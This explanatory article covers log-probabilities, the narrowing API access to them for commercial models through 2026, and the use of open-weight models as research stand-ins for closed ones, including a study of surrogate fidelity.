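# Open-weight models as stand-ins for closed models in research that needs log-probabilities or internals

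## Log-probabilities and the models that still reveal them

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Many studies of these models need those probabilities, or the internal states from which the model computes them. A psychologist may want to know how unexpected a word was, and an engineer how confident a model was in an answer. The companies behind the most capable systems mostly withhold this information. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI sell *closed models*, which outsiders can use only through a website or a programming interface (API). Other developers publish *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so researchers can read every probability and internal state.

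Researchers who need log-probabilities often measure an open-weight model and apply the result to a closed one, explicitly or by implication. The open-weight model is the *stand-in* (papers also say surrogate or proxy), and the closed model is the *target*. The value of this approach depends on *transfer*, the extent to which a finding on the stand-in also holds for the target. Transfer is not guaranteed, because the two models may differ in size, training data, vocabulary, and the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

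What exactly closed models withhold varies from company to company, and even between models that one company sells side by side.

### From logits to log-probabilities

Models work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. For a given context, the network produces one number for each token in the vocabulary, called a *logit*. A higher logit means a likelier token, but logits are not yet probabilities: they can be negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. The *softmax* function converts them. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

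$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. The *log-probability* is the natural logarithm of $p_i$, which works out as

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only three tokens and, given the context "She poured the tea into the", produces logits of 3, 2 and 0 for them. The calculation is as follows.

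| Next token | Logit | *e* to the logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 3 | 20.09 | 70.5% | −0.349 |
| pot | 2 | 7.39 | 25.9% | −1.349 |
| sea | 0 | 1.00 | 3.5% | −3.349 |

A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and lower values mean less likely tokens. *Surprisal* is the log-probability with its sign reversed, so "sea" has a surprisal of 3.349. Language researchers often convert surprisal to bits by dividing it by the natural logarithm of 2, which gives about 4.8 bits for "sea".

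Each log-probability in the table is the logit minus the same constant, 3.349, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. This difference, called the *log-odds* of the two candidates, is convenient because it does not depend on how much probability the model gives to everything else. For "cup" against "pot" it is exactly 1, which makes "cup" about 2.7 times as likely.

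In OpenAI's developer tutorial *Using logprobs* (2023), GPT-4o mini sorts news headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the model answers "Art" with a log-probability of −0.028 (97.2%), and "Sports" comes second at −4.278 (1.4%). For a headline about a new smartphone, it puts essentially all of its probability on "Technology". Someone who saw only the text of the two answers couldn't tell that the first was a closer call.

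A high probability does not guarantee a correct answer. In the same tutorial, the model had to judge whether an article about Ada Lovelace held enough information to answer certain questions. On two questions that the article covered only in part, it replied "False" with 99.1% probability to one and "True" with 99.6% to the other, and OpenAI warns readers to validate such judgements before relying on them. The probability of a word can also be spread over several tokens. For the smartphone headline, the two most likely tokens both print as "Technology" (presumably one of them begins with a space), and for a headline about a mayor, the second most likely token after "Politics" is the fragment "Polit". Two models with different vocabularies may also split the same sentence in different places, which matters when comparing a stand-in with its target token by token.

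To score a whole sentence, one adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier tokens as context:

$$\log P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

If a model gives the four tokens of "The dog barked." log-probabilities of −2.0, −4.5, −3.0 and −0.5, the sentence scores their sum, −10, which is a probability of roughly 1 in 22,000. If "meowed" has a log-probability of −9.0 in place of "barked" and the full stop stays at −0.5, "The dog meowed." scores −16, making it about 400 times less likely. Longer sentences nearly always score lower because they have more terms to add, so researchers who compare texts of different lengths use the average per token, which is −2.5 for "The dog barked." *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the average surprisal. For this sentence it is about 12, meaning that the model was on average as uncertain at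 each step as if it had been choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

The researcher picked the word "meowed", which the model would hardly ever write. Scoring a sentence requires the log-probability of every token in it, however unlikely, and most APIs that return log-probabilities do not provide that.

### Four levels of access

At the lowest level of access, a model returns only text. That is enough for most work on behaviour, such as measuring benchmark scores, refusals, or the effect of rewording a question. Researchers can also estimate the probability of each answer by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but the estimate is rough and sometimes expensive.

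The next level adds *top-K log-probabilities*. For each generated token, the API returns its log-probability and those of the K most likely candidates at that position, where K is usually between 5 and 20. This suits any study in which the answer fits into a single token, such as a multiple-choice letter or a yes or no. Researchers can check calibration (whether answers with 80% probability are right 80% of the time), or remove one part of the input and measure how much the log-odds between two answers change, which is a form of *attribution*. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) suggests similar uses for commercial applications, such as flagging a classification for human review when the top two candidates are too close, and averaging an answer's log-probabilities to estimate how well the retrieved documents support it. The weakness of this level is that if the token of interest is not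 among the top K, researchers learn only that it was no more likely than the last one on the list.

At the third level, the API returns log-probabilities for any text the user supplies. Research on reading needs this because it relates the surprisal of each word to the time people spend on it. Tests of grammatical knowledge that compare the scores of two nearly identical sentences also need it, as do many detectors of machine-written text and tests of whether a model memorised a particular document during training.

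Feeding a chat model a text one token at a time and looking up each next token in the top-K list is not a sound way to get from the second level to the third. It goes wrong even when the token is on the list, because a chat model replies to a text instead of continuing it. OpenAI's tutorial shows the problem. It prompts GPT-4o mini to act as an autocomplete engine, and after "My least favorite TV show" the model gives 49.25% to "is" and 49.25% to "My", so it is as likely to restart the sentence as to continue it. The 49.25% for "is" therefore depends on both English and how the model tends to lay out its replies, and a reading-time study would need a probability that reflects only English.

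The highest level is full access to the model's *internals*: its weights, its activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a text) and its attention patterns (how strongly each token draws on earlier ones). Researchers need this access to find where a model represents a fact, or to alter an activation and see how the output changes. Full access includes the other three levels, so open-weight models are useful well beyond interpretability. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of closed models, where the customer supplies training examples and the company adjusts the weights. This allows experiments on training, but the customer still sees only what the API returns.

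### How access narrowed

The early commercial models routinely offered the third level. GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to outside developers in 2020, and Jurassic-1, which the Israeli company AI21 Labs released in 2021, both scored text that the user supplied. In OpenAI's API, a setting called `echo` returned the prompt with a log-probability for each of its tokens. In October 2023 OpenAI stopped offering this for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, and kept it only for its base models, which have had no such training.

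Two months later, in December 2023, OpenAI partly restored access. Its chat models began returning log-probabilities for the tokens they generated, with up to five alternatives at each position. The limit later rose, and in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirms that requesting the top 20 works on GPT-4.1 nano. The models still did not return log-probabilities for prompt tokens.

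Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, came next. For most of the early GPT-5 series, requests for log-probabilities failed with an error message that reasoning models do not support them. GPT-5.1 and some of its successors let users switch reasoning off and then returned log-probabilities, though not reliably. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a forum thread from early 2026, one user ran the same requests on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4. All four returned the log-probability of the chosen token. Only GPT-5.1 also returned several alternatives, up to the five that the user tried, while the other three failed with a server error once the user requested two. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got the error from GPT-5.4 mini. *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post from January 2026, reports that both models returned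 an empty list of log-probabilities when the user also required the answer in a fixed data format. This evidence comes from a handful of customers, but they give their settings and some of their code, and they are unlikely to have been wrong about receiving the numbers.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove every log-probability setting from their requests unless they set reasoning effort to `none`. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no `none` setting, so requests to them can never include log-probability settings. The cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do have it, as does GPT-6 Sol. These three probably return log-probabilities with reasoning off, although the guide does not state this outright.

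How much does the ban cost research? Less than it seems in one respect. Write $x$ for the question, $a$ for the answer and $r$ for the chain of reasoning. The probability that the model gives answer $a$ is then an average over all the chains that it might have written:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

An API that returned log-probabilities with reasoning on would report only the probability of the answer given the one chain that the model wrote. If half of the possible chains favoured B and half favoured C, and the model nearly always gave the answer its chain had reached, the API would report about 99% for B on some runs and about 99% for C on others, when the true figure for each is 50%. The top-K values of a reasoning model would therefore be a poor measure of its overall confidence. With reasoning off, the values do measure the model's overall confidence, but many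 customers never run the model that way on hard problems.

Google offered log-probabilities later than other providers and withdrew them sooner. In July 2025 Dong, a Google engineer, announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform, with between 1 and 20 alternatives per token. The announcement said the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box", which oversells the feature, because log-probabilities show which alternatives came close but not why. Customers found the feature hard to depend on. A user in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* describes nearly a year in which access was introduced, moved between two of Google's interfaces and was then removed.

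Google then stopped returning log-probabilities altogether for the Gemini 3 generation. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, customers report the day on which requests for them began to fail on the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, having worked until then. This must have been after 19 February 2026, when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some months later J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply was that the behaviour was "WAI" ("working as intended") and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities.

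Google's documentation changed to match. An older English copy of Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* has a section on the log-probabilities of output tokens. A Japanese copy, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, has sample code for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it dates from May 2026 or later. It lacks the section, although a leftover introductory line still mentions settings that return more detail about tokens. The log-probability settings are also missing from Google's newer interface for Gemini, as a developer points out in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

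Gemini 2.5 is the remaining option at Google. One customer in the Vertex thread wrote that it had stopped returning log-probabilities too, but J_Kvt reported still getting them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a post that must be later than 21 July 2026 because it mentions Gemini 3.6 Flash. Since 18 September 2026, however, Google has limited the 2.5 models to people who had already used them.

xAI, the maker of the Grok models, followed a similar path with less commotion. Its API reference, xAI's *Chat Completions*, still describes log-probabilities with up to eight alternatives per token, then adds that Grok 4.20 and newer models do not support them. Anthropic's Claude exposes none. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a page for developers who want to run code written for OpenAI's models on Claude, lists both log-probability settings as "Ignored". Neither company's API returns an error in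 such a case. It drops the request for log-probabilities and sends back an ordinary answer, so a script written for an older model will run to the end and leave an empty column in the data.

### Where things stood at the end of 2026

| Company | Models | Log-probabilities of generated tokens | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chat models without reasoning, such as GPT-4.1 nano | Yes, up to 20 alternatives | Since December 2023, at first with 5 |
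| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-codex, 5.4 | Yes with reasoning off, with faults | User tests, early 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently yes with reasoning off | Guide of 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Guide of 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 | Unclear: absent from the GPT-6 guide | End of 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Yes, by the latest user report | Since July 2025; past users only since 18 September 2026 |
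| Google | Gemini 3.x | No | Previews cut off after 19 February 2026; forum reply after 21 July 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen, Neon | Unclear: absent from the migration guide | Released 13 October and 10, 12 and 18 November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude | No | 2026 |
| xAI | Grok before 4.20 | Yes, up to 8 alternatives | Before April 2026 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 and newer | No | Since April 2026 |

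Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* give the dates for three of the Gemini 4 models. The date for Grok is when the model arrived on Google's platform, which Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* gives as 14 April 2026.

It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 provide log-probabilities. OpenAI's guide only covers models up to GPT-6.1. Google Cloud lists the settings that developers must remove when they upgrade from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4, and log-probabilities are not on the list. It seems more likely that they are missing because the Gemini 3 models had already lost the feature than because Gemini 4 accepts them.

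Some recent closed models still return log-probabilities, although researchers sometimes write that no frontier model does. GPT-5.4 returned them in 2026, and three models of the GPT-6 family appear to do so with reasoning off. The claim is roughly right if it refers only to each company's strongest model, with GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 as open cases. A study that needs only the log-odds between two short answers may therefore still be able to use a recent OpenAI model, and researchers should check this before choosing a stand-in. No model in the table offers the third level, scoring text that the user supplies, so these exceptions don't help with reading times or sentence comparisons.

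Several related controls have also disappeared, some of which offered workarounds. *Logit bias* lets the user add a number to the logit of a chosen token. Adding *b* raises that token's log-odds against all the others by exactly *b*, so a researcher could push a rare token into the top-K list, read its value and subtract *b*. xAI marks the setting as unsupported and Anthropic ignores it. *Temperature* divides the model's logits before the softmax step. At a temperature of 0.5, "cup" in the example above would rise from 71% to 88%. Anyone who estimates probabilities by counting repeated answers has to know the temperature, but OpenAI (when reasoning is on) and Google Cloud (for Gemini 4) now tell developers to remove it from their requests. Google Cloud also rules out prefilled turns for Gemini 4. In a prefilled turn, the user writes the opening of the model's reply and the model continues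 it, which was the closest a chat model came to plain continuation of a text.

The companies have explained very little of this. OpenAI's guide, xAI's reference and Anthropic's table state the restriction without giving a reason, and the reply on Google's forum confirms only that the change was deliberate. Google does attribute closing Gemini 2.5 to new users to a shortage of capacity, but that is unrelated to log-probabilities. Outside researchers usually point to secrecy, because log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, such as the width of its layers or its numerical precision, and competitors can use them to train a copy. That motive is plausible, and the restrictions did tighten after researchers had published such attacks, but the timing is only circumstantial evidence.

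## Why researchers use open-weight models, and which ones

Log-probabilities are only one reason to download a model, and probably not the most common one. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews several hundred papers for uses of model weights that an API would not allow. It finds that researchers most often download a model to train it further.

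### What researchers do with the weights

CSET started with eight families of open-weight models. A family is the set of models a developer releases under one name, usually in several sizes. To qualify, a family had to be released by April 2024, have a model among the 100 most downloaded on Hugging Face (the main site for sharing open-weight models), and appear at least four times on that site's leaderboard. Alibaba's Qwen and Qwen-1.5 each missed one criterion, but CSET included them to get more Chinese models. CSET then searched a database of more than 260 million scholarly works for papers that named a family in the title or abstract. Among those with at least two citations, it reviewed up to 100 of the most cited for each family, for a total of 557 papers, or 516 without duplicates.

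They used the abstracts to remove papers that only mentioned a model, and papers that only prompted a model and studied its replies, since a closed model would be enough for that. They then searched the full text of the remaining papers and recorded a use only where they could quote a passage showing it. This left 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed the weights, or 242 after removing duplicates.

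In about 67% of these papers, researchers fine-tuned a model, usually on a small set of examples for a particular task. In 27% they examined a model's internals, and in 27% they compressed a model so that it would run on less hardware. A paper can count in more than one category. Researchers modified a model in some other way in 16% of the papers, trained one further on large amounts of general text in 8%, and combined several models in 8%. Three papers measured how models ran on particular hardware.

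About 70 papers examined internals. One team found that a minor edit to a specific layer of a model could lead to misaligned answers about biotechnology and finance. Another identified a few layers in Llama 2 and Mistral that were critical for safety, and edited them to make the models harder to trick into giving harmful answers. None of CSET's categories is specifically about log-probabilities, so we can't tell from the count how many papers needed only those.

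For comparison, Miller and colleagues at CSET reviewed about 200 papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3. Of these, 129 used the model they named, all through prompting rather than fine-tuning. Because OpenAI sold fine-tuning for some of its models, the team searched separately for papers that used it and found eight, on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which brought the total to 137.

The contrast is partly due to CSET's exclusion of open-model papers that only used prompting. It still gives a fair picture of how little researchers can do with a closed model beyond sending it text. During the CSET project, OpenAI halved the data limit for its fine-tuning service to 512 megabytes, and the service reported only a few summary figures about the training. In one of the closed-model papers, researchers could measure the models' confidence in their answers only by prompting the models to state it, and the stated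 confidence tended to be too high. This method did not do significantly worse than methods with full access to internals, but the researchers acknowledged that having the logits would have eased some of their difficulties.

The sample misses every paper that uses a model without naming it in the title or abstract, and it favours work old enough to have collected citations. The popularity threshold also excludes models that researchers value for other reasons, such as OLMo, whose training data are public. Most importantly, CSET did not record which system the researchers wanted to draw conclusions about. Someone who compresses Llama 3 to fit on a phone, for example, is interested in Llama 3 itself, not in a closed model. The figures therefore show how many kinds of research depend on open weights, but not how often an open-weight model takes the place of a closed one.

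### Small models, mostly from 2023

Most models in the sample have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. GPT-2, the oldest, has at most 1.5 billion. The last column of the table shows scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single number. Where Epoch AI has scored several sizes from a family, the column gives the lowest and highest scores.

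| Family (developer) | Released | Papers naming it | Papers reviewed | Papers that needed weights | Epoch AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Feb–Nov 2019 | 1,163 | 100 | 49 | none |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 2023 | 522 | 100 | 58 | 98–113 |
| Falcon (TII) | June–Sept 2023 | 229 | 100 | 12 | 94–104 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Sept 2023 | 35 | 35 | 11 | none |
| Mistral (Mistral AI) | Oct 2023 | 197 | 100 | 66 | 111 (Mistral 7B) |
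| Qwen-1.5 (Alibaba) | Feb 2024 | 11 | 11 | 6 | none |
| Phi-3 (Microsoft) | Apr 2024 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 117–121 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | Apr 2024 | 226 | 100 | 50 | 116–123 |

The number of papers naming a model family better indicates its popularity than the number that needed weights, because CSET stopped at 100 papers per family for the latter count. GPT-2 is named in the most papers by a wide margin, though it had a head start of more than four years.

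Cost probably explains much of the preference for small models. CSET estimates that models of 7 to 70 billion parameters can run on a single graphics processor (GPU) or a small cluster of them. Of the papers, 87% had at least one author at a university or other educational institution. The best open-weight model at the end of 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The Chinese technology journalist 问舟 (2026) puts its weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Holding them in memory would take 70 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, or 18 for the compressed version. Few university groups could run the model themselves, even though anyone can download it.

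### The distance to the frontier

Defenders of stand-ins can point out that the best open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of overall capability. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, at a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

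When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. That lag grows until researchers replace the stand-in, and they usually keep the same model throughout a project that takes a year to plan, run and publish.

Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI's index put the best open-weight models an average of four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is wider on tests of computer hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for such tasks, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A researcher who needs a stand-in for a particular ability should therefore check the lag on that ability. All of these figures leave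 out closed models that companies have not released, but this matters little if the target is a product that people can use.

The models in CSET's sample lag much further behind closed models. The highest-scoring of them, Llama 3-70B, has 123 points on Epoch AI's index, while the first version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 126. By Raschka's method, Llama 3-70B was therefore more than three and a half years behind in December 2026, compared with three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The strongest closed model on the index in November 2026 was Claude Fable 5.2 with 174 points, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That is about 50 points above Llama 3-70B and about 75 above Llama 2-7B, but these gaps are rough because Epoch AI revised the index between these scores.

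Size accounts for a good part of this. Meta released Llama 3.1 in several sizes in July 2024. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, scored 129, the same as OpenAI's flagship GPT-4o from two months before. The version with 8 billion parameters scored 116. A researcher who chose it because it fitted on the available hardware gave up 13 points, more than the 8-point gap between the best open-weight and best closed models in 2026.

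CSET's sample ends in 2024, and many researchers have presumably moved to newer models since, which helps a good deal because small models have improved. Gemma 3 27B, which Google released in March 2025 and which fits on one large GPU, scores 131. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Epoch AI lists as the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, reached 145 in February 2026. A stand-in at either level would still score about 30 to 40 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The reported three-month lag of open-weight models is therefore a poor guide to the gap in a given paper, and readers need to check which model the paper used.

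A capability score is also a crude guide to whether a finding on an open model will hold for a closed one. A weak model may process an ordinary English sentence in much the same way as a strong one, while two models with equal scores may refuse different requests because their developers trained them to behave differently. A large gap in scores is a reason to ask for evidence that the finding transfers, but that evidence has to come from comparing the two models on the property being studied.

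### The case against studying closed models

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that testing the closed model itself, as far as its API allows, is not a workable alternative to using a stand-in for most scientific purposes. By a closed model they mean the whole product, such as ChatGPT in a browser, including its hidden processing steps. They see three obstacles to using closed models in research whose results should hold beyond the occasion of the test.

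They call the first the *versioning problem*. A result about a model is useful only if the name still refers to the same model next month, and companies update their products regularly, sometimes without announcing it. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between the March and June versions of 2023. Companies also retire old models. Both GPT-3.5 versions in that comparison are gone, so nobody can repeat the test. Even under a fixed version name, the numerical precision of the weights and the type of hardware can affect the output, and companies rarely disclose either.

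A company could solve much of this by letting users choose an exact version and promising to keep it available for some years. Michaelov and colleagues know of none that promises this. Researchers can report the date of their tests, but this only helps readers see when not to expect the same behaviour. Researchers who use an open-weight model can keep a copy of the model.

How much a model's behaviour drifts between versions depends on the measure. The March and June versions of GPT-4 score 126 and 122 on Epoch AI's broad index, with overlapping margins of error. The prime-number test shows that a narrow skill can change sharply, but not that all of a model's behaviour does.

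The *credit assignment problem* is the difficulty of telling which part of a product produced its behaviour. Besides running a language model, a chat product may add hidden instructions to the user's text (a *system prompt*), search the web, call other software, generate hidden reasoning, or filter the reply. If the product does a sum correctly, an outsider can't tell whether the language model worked it out or a calculator did. Language models react strongly to small changes in wording, so hidden instructions alone can spoil a comparison between two products. Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way for researchers to fix this themselves. Companies would have to offer the bare model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3. The problem is probably milder for an API than for a chat website, because developers can write their own system prompt and leave web search off, but they still can't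 verify what else the company has added.

Michaelov and colleagues use the term *information restriction problem* for the loss of everything that text output leaves out. For example, a doctor who uses a model for diagnosis would want to know how likely the second and third candidates were. The model can write percentages if asked, but they may not match the probabilities it computes. Another example is a test of whether a model's text fits the physical world. Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. "Leaves" is an unlikely word here but a sensible one, and "water" is impossible. The test is whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". Its written answer won't show this, because its first choice is probably some other word. Free text is also hard to score, because a correct answer can be worded in countless ways,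 and automatic scoring methods, including the use of a second model as judge, make systematic errors.

Which of these obstacles matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. Michaelov and colleagues distinguish six goals:

| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a thing (existence proof) | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that someone can check | Yes | Yes |
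| Evaluate how a model behaves | Only in principle, if one deals with versioning | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if one deals with versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, if one deals with all three problems | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from internals | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

The table is more lenient about evaluation than the text, where Michaelov and colleagues count credit assignment as a threat to evaluation too. The table and text are consistent if evaluation means testing the product as a whole, without any claim about the language model inside it. Michaelov and colleagues explicitly allow such testing, provided that the version is stable.

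One objection they answer is that researchers have to use closed models because only those have the most advanced abilities. Michaelov and colleagues reply that claims that closed models are better rest on comparisons that the three problems make unreliable, so reported performance alone is no reason to choose a closed model. This seems too strong, since it would also make the measured gaps between open and closed models worthless, yet Raschka and Epoch AI, using different indices, both find that open models lag by a few months. Versioning and hidden components could easily account for a few points on an index, but hardly for the 50 points between Llama 3-70B and Claude Fable 5.2.

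Another objection is that open-weight models take money and expertise to run. Michaelov and colleagues answer that convenience can't make an unreliable inference reliable, and that help is available. Free software libraries handle most of the programming, and several companies run open-weight models for customers at low cost, sometimes with log-probabilities. Two shared public facilities, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) in the United States and the European Deep Inference Fabric (eDIF), give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models. With NNsight, a software tool from the team behind NDIF, researchers can read and alter a model's activations without owning the hardware. Depending on which models they host, these facilities could do more than anything else to give university groups access to larger stand-ins.

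Michaelov and colleagues are perhaps too generous in saying that the commercial hosts all resolve the versioning problem. A host may compress the weights to a lower numerical precision to save money, and they list precision as a source of irreproducible results. A careful researcher would have to ask the host what precision it uses.

They don't consider open weights enough for every study. A high test score means little if the questions also appeared in the training data, which is hard to check because most developers of open-weight models don't publish that data. For questions about how training shapes behaviour, they recommend the few models released with their data, code and intermediate versions, such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM.

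### Drawing conclusions about a closed product

All of this is advice on which model to study to learn about language models in general. Researchers who use a stand-in want to draw conclusions about a particular closed model, such as GPT or Gemini, and the argument for open weights does not justify those conclusions. Llama 3 may be much better to study and still differ from the closed model in the respect that matters to their research.

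The obstacles to studying a closed model directly also make it hard to validate a stand-in for it. If a researcher shows in March that an open-weight model predicts a closed model's answers, and the closed model changes in June, the match needs testing again. A finding on bare weights could also be true of the language model inside a product but wrong about the product itself, because a filter or a system prompt changes what users see. Testing whether the two models reach their answers in the same way would require comparing their internals, and researchers can only see those of the open-weight model.

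Even general claims about "language models" involve some extrapolation. They also cover closed models, which include the most capable language models, so a claim based on a few 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 extends to systems very unlike those in the sample. Michaelov and colleagues argue that an updated version of a model may behave unpredictably, citing studies in which a model's internal workings or performance changed abruptly as it learned from more data. The same evidence counts against inferring a frontier system's properties from those of Llama 2-7B.

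A general claim is more convincing when models of different sizes and from different developers all show the effect, especially if one of them is closed. Miller and colleagues describe two papers that tested both open and closed models. In one, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 and the first Llama on invented facts of the form "A is B", and both models failed to infer that B is A. In the other, researchers weakened the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 by training them on a handful of harmful examples. Neither experiment required log-probabilities or internals, so the researchers could test the closed model directly instead of assuming that results from the open one would transfer.

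Some questions can't be answered with a stand-in, however close it is to the frontier. Hundreds of millions of people use a few commercial systems, and a study of how those systems affect their users has to examine the systems themselves, including their filters and hidden instructions. Michaelov and colleagues accept such studies and compare them with earlier research on gender bias in Google Translate, where the product was the proper object of study. They accept research on harmful outputs for the same reason.

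The exception covers a large share of safety research, because safety researchers often want to know what the most capable available systems can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. GLM-5.2, from June, was the best open-weight model at hacking that AISI had tested, and it performed like closed models from the previous November and February. If AISI had tested only open-weight models that spring, it would have missed the jump.

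A single successful attack is enough to support a warning of this sort. If a system has broken into a simulated network once, it can do so, whatever the company changes afterwards. It is harder to justify reassurance from a closed model's failure to carry out an attack, because the result applies only to the version tested that day and may have depended on a filter that the company will later remove.

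## Testing whether open models can explain GPT and Gemini models

Researchers who use a stand-in usually have to assume that their finding transfers, because checking would require access to the closed model that they don't have. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing closed and open-weight models on tasks where log-probabilities are enough to show which parts of the input drove a model's answer. The team works at Meta, which makes the Llama models. The study first appeared in mid-2026, and a correction in the revised version of November 2026 changes what its main result means.

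### What two log-probabilities reveal about a model's internals

A language model turns the text it has read into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and computes the next token from it. Call this final representation $h$. Every token $t$ in the vocabulary has a fixed vector $u_t$ of the same length, and the token's logit is the dot product $h \cdot u_t$, which means that the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The softmax step subtracts the same constant from every logit. An API that returns 20 log-probabilities does not reveal that constant, but it drops out of the log-odds:

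$$\log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}) = h \cdot u_{\text{true}} - h \cdot u_{\text{false}} = h \cdot v, \qquad v = u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}}$$

The direction $v$ is fixed for a given model, so two numbers from an API measure how far the model's final representation points from "false" towards "true", even though the outsider knows neither $h$ nor $v$.

In a toy model whose vectors have two entries, let $h = (2, 1)$, $u_{\text{true}} = (1.5, 0.5)$ and $u_{\text{false}} = (0.5, 1)$. The logits for true and false are then 3.5 and 2. If the vocabulary has one other token, with a logit of 1, the log-probabilities are −0.27 and −1.77, and their difference is 1.5. Adding a thousand more tokens with a logit of 0 lowers the log-probabilities to −3.45 and −4.95, but the difference is still 1.5. Computing the difference from the model's internal vectors, as $h \cdot v$ with $v = u_{\text{true}}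 - u_{\text{false}} = (1, -0.5)$, also gives 1.5.

Researchers can measure how much a sentence in the prompt matters by deleting it and asking the question again. Suppose that without the sentence $h$ becomes $(0.5, -1)$. The log-odds fall to 1.0, so the sentence had pushed the model towards "true" by 0.5, which is its attribution. The representation moved a distance of 2.5, mostly in directions that barely affect the answer. A move of the same length straight along $v$ would have changed the log-odds by 2.8. With an open-weight model, researchers can see how far the representation moved (the *magnitude*) and how well the move lined up with $v$ (the *alignment*), whereas with a closed model they can see only the 0.5 change in log-odds.

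Models can write "true" in several ways, so Chlenski and colleagues summed the probabilities of nine variants of each label, with different capitalization and leading characters. The sum is no longer exactly linear in $h$, but on the open models it stayed very close to the difference between two single tokens.

### Four kinds of fidelity

The study's term for how well a stand-in represents its target is *surrogate fidelity*. It comes in four kinds:

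| Kind of fidelity | What is compared | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The two models' log-odds on each prompt | Log-probabilities of both |
| Attribution | The change in each model's log-odds after each deletion | Log-probabilities of both |
| Mechanistic | The same internal signal in both models, such as attention to each sentence | Internals of both |
| Cross-level | An internal signal in the stand-in and the attributions of the target | Internals of the stand-in, log-probabilities of the target |

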